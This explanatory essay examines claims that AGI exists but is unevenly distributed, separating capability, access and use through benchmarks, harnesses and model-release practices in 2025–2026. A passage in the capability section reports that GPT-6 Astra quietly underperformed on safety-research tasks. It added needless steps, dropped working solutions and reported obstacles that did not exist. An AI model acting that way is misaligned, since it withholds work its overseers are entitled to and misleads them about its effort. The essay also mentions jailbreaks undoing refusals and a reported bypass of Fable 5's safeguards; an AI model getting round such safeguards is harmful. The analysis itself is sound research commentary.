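# Capability, access and deployment: how to assess claims about who has advanced AI

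## The claim that advanced AI exists but is unevenly distributed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work. Researchers have no agreed definition or test for it, but in 2026 several people in the industry said that it had arrived. Some writers hold that AGI, or something close to it, already exists and that most people do not have it yet. This claim mixes questions about what a system can do, how many other things it can do, who may use it and who does. People often take evidence on one of these questions as if it settled the others.

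The systems in question are AI models, which are programs that take in text, images or other data and produce an output. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts by training instead of writing by hand. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date. The public frontier excludes models that developers have not released.

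### The statements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day date the arrival of AGI to about this model, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that no contract terms depended on AGI any longer, as they had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

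Brockman was even less precise in an interview before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said the model that crosses most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, he said, but it had not happened that way.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on the social network X over the following weekend, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. In the longer text in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, he also congratulates OpenAI, mentions the more than 100,000 Nvidia processors that trained Astra, and looks forward to 400,000 more. It was his second such announcement of the year. In the first, he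 cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* reports that he had dismissed the term as effectively meaningless not long before the September post. Huang's commercial interest in selling chips is a good reason to ask him for evidence, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

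A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which has a conference and a journal on the subject, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), which reviewed both men's statements and found no definition, test or threshold in either. OpenAI's Charter does define AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Business Standard quotes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Someone could at least try to check whether a system meets that definition by listing kinds of paid work and comparing the system with the people who do them.

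OpenAI did not claim in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, to have met this standard. It published results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The two closest to the Charter's wording are probably Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and AutomationBench, which covers workflows of many steps. Astra scored 59.3% on the first and 41.4% on the second, up from 18.1% on the second for OpenAI's previous model. These success rates alone don't show whether Astra can "outperform humans", because that requires a human score for comparison. The launch also did not include results from one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work, as TechRepublic pointed out in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*.

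Brockman's remarks make most sense as a personal judgement about where a blurred boundary lies. His chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a podcast days earlier that AGI was at best "a very poorly defined term", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. Such judgements can be reasonable, but nobody can check them until the speaker says what would count against them.

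### The Gibson formula

The phrase "unevenly distributed" adapts a saying usually credited to the science-fiction novelist William Gibson: "The future is already here, it's just not very evenly distributed." The line comes from his interviews, and its first use is hard to date. When Gibson repeated it on American public radio in 1999, he introduced it as something he had said many times.

Alberto Romero borrowed the wording for the title of an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, *AGI Is Already Here—It's Just Not Evenly Distributed*. He soon partly retracts the headline's suggestion that AGI is here: "It isn't. I lied. Well—sort of." The subtitle urges readers to learn to prompt AI models, that is, to write better instructions for them, and he worries about the "AI-poor", who lack money or that skill. Surya Dantuluri's short personal note, *AGI diffusion*, makes a broader claim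 that digital intelligence exists, yet much of the world works as it did in 1990. He says some models write code better than most engineers, but drug discovery still takes decades and people still commute to offices that have not changed in half a century.

Dantuluri's examples are weaker evidence for this claim than they appear. Drug discovery could be slow because capable models sit unused, but it could just as well be slow because the models write excellent code and cannot yet do most of what finding a drug requires.

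Anyone who uses Gibson's sentence assumes that the technology exists and leaves open only how widely it has spread. That would have been harmless for mobile phones in 1990, since a doubter could go and look at one. But the existence of AGI is disputed, and a listener who starts arguing about whether it is fairly distributed has already conceded that it exists.

### Four claims in the same words

Someone who says that advanced AI is here but unevenly distributed may mean that **a developer has a stronger model and is withholding it**. This is sometimes true. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November with the weaker GPT-3.5, and released GPT-4 the following March. For half a year, an employee could have truthfully said that OpenAI had a better model than the public did, but this would not have meant that the model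 was AGI.

Or the speaker may mean that **a developer offers a model only to some people**. OpenAI did this with Astra for its first days, giving it to a limited set of organisations, then to paying ChatGPT subscribers and to software developers through its API. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's program send requests to a model running on the developer's or a partner's computers and get answers back. The customer never receives the weights, so the developer can set a price, turn a customer away or block a type of request. At launch, OpenAI had Astra refuse advanced hacking tasks, such as writing working attack code for a software flaw, and planned looser safeguards for defenders in a separate programme. For companies on the Enterprise plan, the model stayed off until an administrator switched it on. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can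 download and run, gives up most of this control.

Romero and Dantuluri are closer to a third claim, that **nearly everyone can use the model and few use it well**. Brockman makes a similar point. ChatGPT has about a billion users, and he told Stratechery that people who treat it as a replacement for a search engine may not benefit from more intelligent models. But OpenAI's launch plan for Astra named the paid subscriptions and left out the free one, so not all of those users have access to Astra.

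The last claim is that **present systems are already general**. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates AGI to the early language models, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. *AGI is Here* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the models of that February "minimum viable AGI". If either is right, anyone who could use a good chatbot already had AGI, so the claim doesn't depend on uneven distribution or a hidden model.

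People easily confuse these claims in conversation. For example, when someone doubts that today's models are general, someone else replies that the laboratories have better ones internally. That may be true, but a report of a stronger model answers the doubt only if it also covers how broad that model's abilities are.

### The argument in four premises

Written out, the full claim needs all of the following:

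1. Some system can do X.
2. The same system does enough other things to count as advanced or general.
3. A named party can use that system.
4. Others cannot use it, or do not.

Premise 1 is the easiest to support, because one well-documented success is strong evidence for it. With Astra's help, OpenAI proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186, and it published the proof. The best earlier bound was 240. The premise would be false if the system failed at the task under the stated conditions, or if people did the hard part and the system only tidied up their work. "With Astra's help" is vague on this last point, so X has to say how much of the work the system did.

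Most of the problems are with premise 2. Better results on X don't support it, because skill and breadth are separate scales: a pocket calculator, in Musser's example, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. The premise fails if the other abilities belong to other systems. The AGI Society gives an example from the same week, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof and Astra had formalized and verified it, though some readers might have credited Astra with the solution. Premise 2 also fails if the system doesn't meet the speaker's own standard for "general". Without such a standard, no result could show the premise to be false, and the September statements have none. Proving that a system is "advanced" doesn't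 prove that it is "general", which is a higher bar.

Whether premise 3 is true depends on which party it names, and "the industry" is too broad. On 3 September the premise was true of the organisations in OpenAI's early group but false of an ordinary subscriber, who had to wait some days. Premise 3 must also concern the same X as premise 1. A subscriber who had Astra by the middle of the month could use it to build a website but not to write attack code, though the model could do both. The premise is false whenever the named party lacks something it needs to get X done, whether that is permission, money, computing power or know-how.

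Premise 4 combines two claims, "cannot" and "do not", that need different evidence. "Cannot" would be false if the others could get the same model, or an equally good one from another developer. "Do not" would be false if usage records showed them using it for X. People can have access to a model and rarely use it, so low use doesn't prove that they lack access, and access tells us little about use. The claim that present systems are already general needs only premises 1 and 2, so evidence about who lacks access doesn't affect it.

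In ordinary life, often only one of premises 1 and 3 is true. Suppose a woman has to move a wardrobe across town. Her neighbour's van could easily carry it, but the neighbour is on holiday and has the keys, so premise 1 is true and premise 3 is false. She can drive her own small car whenever she likes, but the wardrobe won't fit in it, so premise 3 is true and premise 1 is false. In a third case, the neighbour leaves her the keys, which makes both premises true, but she never gets round to moving the wardrobe. A visitor who finds it still in the hall on Monday can't tell which of these things happened without asking about the keys and measuring the van.

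## What it means for a model to have a capability

Premise 1 was that some system can do X, but people use "can" loosely. A model that produced one correct proof among forty wrong ones can, in one sense, prove the theorem. In another sense, so can a model that refuses the request but would comply if it were worded differently. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin offer a definition that people who test models could use. They start from the idea, which goes back at least to G. E. Moore, that a person is able to do something if she would do it were she to try. In their version, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried".

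### The conditional analysis

Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. A single vase would be a poor test, because he could guess correctly. He might also fail in a badly lit room even if he has the skill. And he might get every vase right without the skill, perhaps because he has seen these vases before and memorised the labels, or because the forgeries happen to be in worse condition and he is sorting by wear.

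Language models often succeed in Kevin's last two ways. The early model BERT scored well on a test of whether one statement follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as answering yes whenever the two shared enough words. Its performance dropped when researchers tested it on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. Harding and Sharadin also report that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

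To deal with all of this, they define capability as follows. A model can do X if there is some set of background conditions in which this conditional holds reliably across a range of test questions: *if aiming at X is the best explanation of the model's output, then the output succeeds at X.*

The first half of the conditional is what they mean by "trying", and it doesn't assume that a model has a will. Testers can check for it by changing the input. If a model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, and should stay the same when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the user first tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer is still correct but no longer depends on the numbers, so addition doesn't explain it. If the user instead asks for a random number between 50 and 60, the model may happen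 to output 57, but it probably won't do so again when the wording changes.

For the second half, testers discard the outputs that weren't attempts and count successes among the rest. If a model gets 100 questions, refuses or goes off topic on 40, and answers 57 of the other 60 correctly, its raw score is 57%. But it succeeded in 95% of its attempts, which is the better guide to what it can do. Harding and Sharadin give no general pass mark, since for some harmful abilities a single success may be too many. They warn against relying on the result when only a narrow range of attempts is left. They also want testers to decide in advance how to check whether the model tried. This matters a good deal in arguments about AGI, because otherwise anyone could defend a failed claim by saying that the model hadn't really tried.

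Harding and Sharadin concede that the behavioural check has limits. Almost any change to a sentence changes its correct translation, so for translation there may be no irrelevant change to make. A harder case is a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt can make it produce hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say the training had removed the ability. For such cases, Harding and Sharadin can borrow an amendment from work on human abilities, which requires that some action open to the agent would lead to X. They suggest that an action is open to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce it.

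### Ability, opportunity and the user

"Jian can hit a home run" may be true even when "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" is false. Harding and Sharadin call the first a generic ability and the second a specific one. Philosophers of action often distinguish ability from opportunity in much the same way. For example, a good hitter on the bench has the ability to hit a home run but not the opportunity.

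A content filter can put a model in the same situation. If the filter catches every dangerous answer, the model keeps its generic ability to produce such answers but lacks the specific ability in that product. A model can also have a specific ability without the generic one. Kevin could earn a living at an auction house that sold only vases he had memorised, although he couldn't do the job anywhere else. Similarly, a model could answer every question its users ask because it had memorised those answers, and its users might never find out.

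Both kinds of ability belong to the model. The claim "user U can do X using model M" is instead about a person, and Harding and Sharadin leave a full account of it to other work. A claim about a user can be true when the corresponding claim about the model is false. Perhaps no model can create a working computer virus alone, but an inexperienced programmer could create one with a model's help. Premises 3 and 4 are about users, so testing the model alone can't show whether they are true.

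### Where the model ends

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its weights and its architecture, the plan of the network that the weights fill in. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the rule for choosing among likely next words, the wording of the prompt, the filters and any tools. Much of this makes up what engineers call a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. A model and its harness together make a system. Elicitation means finding the prompts, tools, computing time and tuning that bring out what a model can do.

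They treat the harness as part of the background because testers vary it while the model stays the same, and they acknowledge that this is a convention. Their rule of thumb is that a feature can count as part of the model if it stays fixed across every test of the model. Once a harness becomes very elaborate, for instance by chaining many calls to the model, they think it is better to speak of a new model. "New system" is probably less confusing, since the weights haven't changed.

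One consequence of this definition is that a fair comparison between two models may need different conditions for each, since a prompt that suits one can handicap the other. Harding and Sharadin would have testers look for the conditions in which each model does best, provided that it is still doing the task and not copying an answer out of the prompt. Another consequence is that success is stronger evidence than failure. Reliable success under *some* set of conditions is enough to show that a model has a capability, but nobody can test every set to show that it doesn't. A claim that a model can't do something is therefore always provisional, though it gets stronger as competent people keep trying and failing.

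### Potential, and what would show it

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, applies a similar idea to AGI. One of its principles is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". A system counts if it demonstrably performs the required tasks at the required level, whether or not anyone has put it to work. Morris and colleagues worry that a definition based on deployment would bring in obstacles unrelated to the technology, such as laws, social attitudes and safety concerns. They think OpenAI's Charter definition, which refers to "economically valuable work", has this weakness because a system creates economic value only when somebody uses it. For example, a model might be able to do an accountant's job even in a country that requires a human signature on the accounts.

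Morris and colleagues don't require a model to be deployed before it counts as having a capability, but they do require it to pass a test. A company that says its model would transform medicine if hospitals allowed it would still have to demonstrate the ability. They add that the test should consist of tasks people value in the real world, even if those are harder to score. A model may pass a simplified version of a job but fail at the job itself, which is one reason some researchers now use real freelance projects as tests. The principle seems right, but a test result supports a claim about capability only as far as the test resembles the work.

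Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, that a score on even a good test is only indirect evidence of capability. Testers infer capability from the score using a theory of what capability is, which they seldom state. Most benchmarks report the average share of correct answers. This fits classical test theory, in which a score is a true value plus random error and every question is equally informative.

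Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates ability from the same answers but accounts for the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. If one model gets 60% right on questions of difficulty −1 and another gets 60% right on questions of difficulty +1, their accuracy is equal, but the formula puts their abilities at about −0.6 and 1.4. Jo and Wilson tested seven small open-weight models and found that one had the same accuracy on two sets of tasks but a lower estimated ability on the set with the easier questions.

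Jo and Wilson's more damaging point is that both theories assume a test-taker's mistakes are random. People make random slips, but a model's score can shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the settings and the surrounding instructions, and repeating the test under the same conditions won't average the shift away. Some engineers reply that a benchmark is only a quick tool for comparing versions. Jo and Wilson accept that use, but the assumptions start to matter when somebody quotes the score as proof of general progress.

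### Two scores for one model: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs it, scores a model on how many actions it needs compared with people. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1% for that level rather than a proportional 10%. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that the model solved 60% of the games.

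When GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model scored 62.7% on the standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes down. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, condensing a long conversation so that it still fits into the model's input. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a similar gap in November for OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% with an adapter.

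| Model | Standard harness | With reasoning kept and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The two headline figures for GPT-6 Astra aren't strictly comparable, because each is the best result from six levels of reasoning effort. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% in one harness and 99.9% in the other. With reasoning effort turned off, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. The higher headline result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

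The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is half right. The weights were identical in both runs, so the harness does account for the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%. But the harness contains no knowledge of the games and chooses no moves. It gives the model back its own earlier working. Nobody would call a chess player weak because she played badly with her notes confiscated and her memory wiped after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol, with a similar arrangement, reached only 38.3%. The comparison is rough, because the games were different and OpenAI ran that test itself, but it suggests that most of Astra's advance over Sol came from the model.

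On the conditional analysis, the 99.9% score is the better evidence of what Astra can do in games of this kind. The 62.7% score measures how well it plays with only its own visible notes. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage under those conditions too, which is a reasonable but additional requirement for something called general. ARC Prize does not take even the higher score as proof of AGI, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

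A harness can also supply reasoning that the model would otherwise have to do itself. In tests that The Decoder described in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built a harness by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The ability belonged to the system, and much of it came from the people who had worked out a strategy. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, makes a similar distinction. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every API customer can use. He admits that different settings for different companies make comparisons less even, and wants settings and costs reported.

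Harding and Sharadin's worry about Kevin's shortcuts also applies to Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, nearly four times the previous record. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one Witness puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The creator of Witness thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, though the test can't reveal what data Anthropic used. If Opus 5 was trained on such puzzles, it has a real ability, but a narrower one than learning unfamiliar games.

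### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is an older and less clear-cut case. The Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students with six problems, each worth seven points. After the 2025 contest, MathArena, a project that tests models on fresh competition problems, gave the problems to the leading public models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 13 of 42 points (31%), which was short of a bronze medal. The test was already fairly generous, because MathArena had each model write 32 candidate answers and select the best one for grading.

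Within days, Huang and Yang (2025) reported that the same model could solve five of the six problems, enough for gold. In their pipeline, the model drafts a proof, improves it, and then checks it for errors under a separate set of instructions. The model fixes any errors it finds, and the cycle repeats until the proof passes several checks in a row. They first called their paper *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*. After Grok 4 and GPT-5 also solved five problems with the pipeline, they shifted the credit from the model to the pipeline by changing the title to *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*.

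Both titles are defensible. The model wrote all the mathematics, and the instructions to draft, check and repair would suit almost any proof, so on the conditional analysis Gemini 2.5 Pro had the ability to win gold in July 2025. But the pipeline does more than Astra's adapter, because it controls when the model checks its work and when it stops, and it uses far more computing time. A student who typed a problem into a chat window that summer had no such pipeline and would usually have got a wrong proof, so the model's ability to win gold did not mean that ordinary users could win gold with it.

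### Failure that isn't inability

Refusal is the simplest case. Developers train models to refuse some requests, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly changes how often a model tries, and that it still succeeds about as often when it does try. Their evidence is that a little further training or a cleverly worded prompt, known as a jailbreak, can undo the refusals. A benchmark that counts refusals as wrong answers will therefore underrate the model.

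Weak elicitation is harder to spot, because the model does attempt the task. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so poorly on the games. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also cut off the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history roughly tripled the score and cut the text the model generated to a sixth. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but it already used these settings in its own products, and Chollet largely accepted the point in his response.

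A model can also appear to work normally while doing less than it could. In August 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra was behaving oddly during safety research into keeping AI models under control. It added needless preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One researcher made no progress for days until switching to another model, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

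OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one version look like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Hidden checklists measured how much of the work Astra completed. It completed about 10% of the items under the safety framing and about 16% under the other, according to OpenAI's November report, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

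This is very close to Harding and Sharadin's check for trying. New variable names don't change what a programming task requires, so if completing the task fully explained Astra's output, they should have made no difference. Something else must be part of the explanation, and OpenAI's further analysis suggests that it is ethical doubt. IT之家 reports that the gap was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI excluded open refusals, and 4.7 points after it also excluded runs in which the model's written reasoning stated an intention to hold back without telling the user. The gap fell to 0.75 points when OpenAI excluded every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. An instruction to be careful increased the gap by half.

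These figures show only an association, since the runs with doubts may have differed in other ways. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. It found no sign in the reasoning records that Astra was underperforming to hide its abilities or to influence decisions about its release, though the records may not reveal every motive. There is also some evidence that Astra had the ability all along. When OpenAI subtracted the changes that one training dataset had made to the weights, performance on the safety tasks rose and the gap vanished. Strictly speaking, this produces a different model, but Harding and Sharadin allow that if a small adjustment is enough to bring out an ability, the original model probably had it.

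The 10% is too low as a measure of Astra's skill in safety research. The 16% may also be too low, because ethical doubts appeared in some of Astra's ordinary capabilities work as well, though less often.

### Gains that don't come from the model

Refusals and bad harnesses hide what a model can do. People can also add to what a model can do without changing its weights. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call these improvements "non-model gains" in *Position*, a paper on AI governance. One source is using more computing power when the model runs, which lets it reason for longer or combine many attempts. With one such technique, a small open-weight model from the Qwen family performed about as well as o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

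Better harnesses are another source of capability gains. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Goemans and colleagues point out that a harness design spreads freely once people know it, and costs very little compared with training a model. An outsider may also find a better design than the developer did. Goemans and colleagues expect elaborate harnesses to add more as models improve, so the model still matters. For example, a pipeline that repeatedly checks its own proofs is of little use if the model can't recognise a mistake.

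Some gains depend on assets that few people have, such as classified data, undisclosed software flaws or specialised military hardware. A government that combines a model with its own secret files might get results that the developer could not have produced in any test. Goemans and colleagues say the size of this effect is very hard to estimate because outsiders can't see the assets, but they cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would have. Two organisations with identical weights may therefore have systems of very different ability. Goemans and colleagues write that, for this reason, developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of what the model can do in the abstract.

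## Release and access: who is able to use a model

Premise 3 was that a named party can use the system. This is a claim about access, a given person's or organisation's practical ability to use the model. People often try to settle it by asking whether a model is "out", which is a question about release, a developer's decision to make a model or part of it available to some outside group. Access also takes money, computing power and skill, so a developer can publish every part of a system and most of the people it affects may still have no way to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, complain that people use "release" and "access" interchangeably.

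### Six levels of release

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) presents a widely used scale and examines how developers released their models between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | The model in steps over a planned period | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
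| Hosted | A web page or app to type into | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A connection for their own programs, sometimes with tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The weights, training data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

A model can move along the scale, as GPT-2 did when its weights became downloadable. Staged release is a timetable for such moves, so it overlaps with the other levels. Solaiman treats gating as a separate choice. A developer that offers a hosted, API or downloadable model must still decide whether to admit everyone or only selected people. Gating works badly for weights because anyone who receives the file can pass it on. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image model Stable Diffusion on its own servers, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

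An API avoids this problem. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Under structured access, the developer keeps the file and lets people use the tool within limits. The developer can then watch for misuse and withdraw a function that turns out to be harmful. Publishing only part of the software is a poor substitute. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the code that makes it produce text, because its replies were often offensive. People couldn't use the chatbot at all unless they found replacement code online, which gave them full use of it.

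### Downloadable but out of reach

Solaiman and colleagues divide access into three parts. Resourcing is the hardware and money needed to run a model. Technical usability covers the interface, the API, age and country restrictions, and the skill a user needs. Utility is whether the model is useful to a particular person, which can depend on whether it handles their language or accepts images. They used these categories to compare four of the strongest models of early 2025, two open-weight and two closed. The prices below are per million tokens (the word fragments developers bill by), with the input price first and the output price second.

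| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Cost of chips to run it yourself | $200,000–300,000 | $256,000 | Not possible | Not possible |
| API price | $5 / $16 | $0.27 / $1.10 | $10 / $30 | $3 / $15 |
| Languages listed | 8 | About 70 | 27 | 13 |
| Accepts images | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Anyone could download Llama 3.1 405B, but it could not run on an ordinary laptop. It needed at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about $25,000 each, plus servers and electricity. Running it at full precision with the longest documents took twelve chips. People outside OpenAI could not download GPT-4, but they needed only a browser to use it. ChatGPT reached about a billion users this way.

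People without the chips to run an open-weight model can still use one through a company that hosts it and sells access through an API. DeepSeek-V3 was by far the cheapest of the four to use this way. The host can charge customers, filter their requests or refuse them service, much as a closed developer can, but they may be able to switch to another host. A second option is a distilled model, which is a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. One distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, runs on a personal computer, but it is a different and weaker model, so someone who has it does not have R1.

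### What each gate changes

**Permission** normally changes a user's access without changing the model. Under *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's October rules for security professionals, the company may turn down an organisation if it cannot confirm who the applicant is, if a government might compel the applicant to share its access, or if the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. But some permissions unlock a different model. In April 2026, OpenAI gave its most trusted security customers GPT-5.4-Cyber, whose weights it had changed through further training (fine-tuning) for security work. These customers therefore had both different permissions and a different model from everyone else.

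**Price and usage limits** don't change the weights either, but they do affect what a user can get out of the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's best generally available model for technical work at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, or as part of a paid subscription. Someone who can't pay for the repeated checking used to win the Olympiad gold, for example, will get worse results from the same weights.

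When computing power is short, users of a hosted model face limits or delays. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June with a plan to remove it from subscriptions after two weeks and restore it when there was enough capacity. People who run an open-weight model at home have to supply their own computing power. To fit a large model onto fewer chips, they sometimes store its weights less precisely or remove some of them, which can make it perform worse.

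**Safeguards** may refuse a request or send it to another model. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for requests about hacking, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by collecting its answers. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. In Anthropic's hacking tests with the classifiers set to block requests instead of rerouting them, Fable 5 made no progress. A tester who had only the public product might have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't hack, because the safeguards kept it from responding. Unlike adding classifiers, training a model to refuse changes its weights, although on Harding and Sharadin's account it mostly changes how often the model tries.

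Two people with the same subscription can get very different results because one is more skilled at using the model. A good interface narrows this gap without changing the model. A language barrier can be a problem of access or capability. If an app's instructions exist only in English, a Thai speaker has an access problem. If the model writes bad Thai, it lacks a capability, and paying more or getting permission to use it won't fix that.

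### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

On 7 April 2026, *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose Anthropic model that the company judged too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Anthropic gave access to eleven named partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use, after which it would charge $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. Nolan (2026), reporting the launch for Fortune, called the model "unreleased", as Anthropic did, although about fifty organisations had access to it. In Solaiman's terms, it was a gated API release.

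Much of the evidence on who felt excluded in April is second-hand. Anton Leicht, in *Cut Off*, writes that security start-ups in San Francisco, technology contractors on the American east coast and allied governments found only US corporations on the partner list. He does not name any of these start-ups, contractors or governments. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, sided with Anthropic, arguing that the software industry needed time to prepare.

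*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended access on 2 June to about 150 additional organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

A week later, Anthropic launched two products built on one new model. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had the hacking safeguards lifted, while paying customers in general got Claude Fable 5, which had all its safeguards on. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic released this public version less than three months after saying it thought no existing safeguard was sufficient. For either product, Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens read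 and $50 per million written, which was less than half of what Mythos Preview cost.

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either product, inside or outside the United States. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both products off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. The government was worried about a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too.

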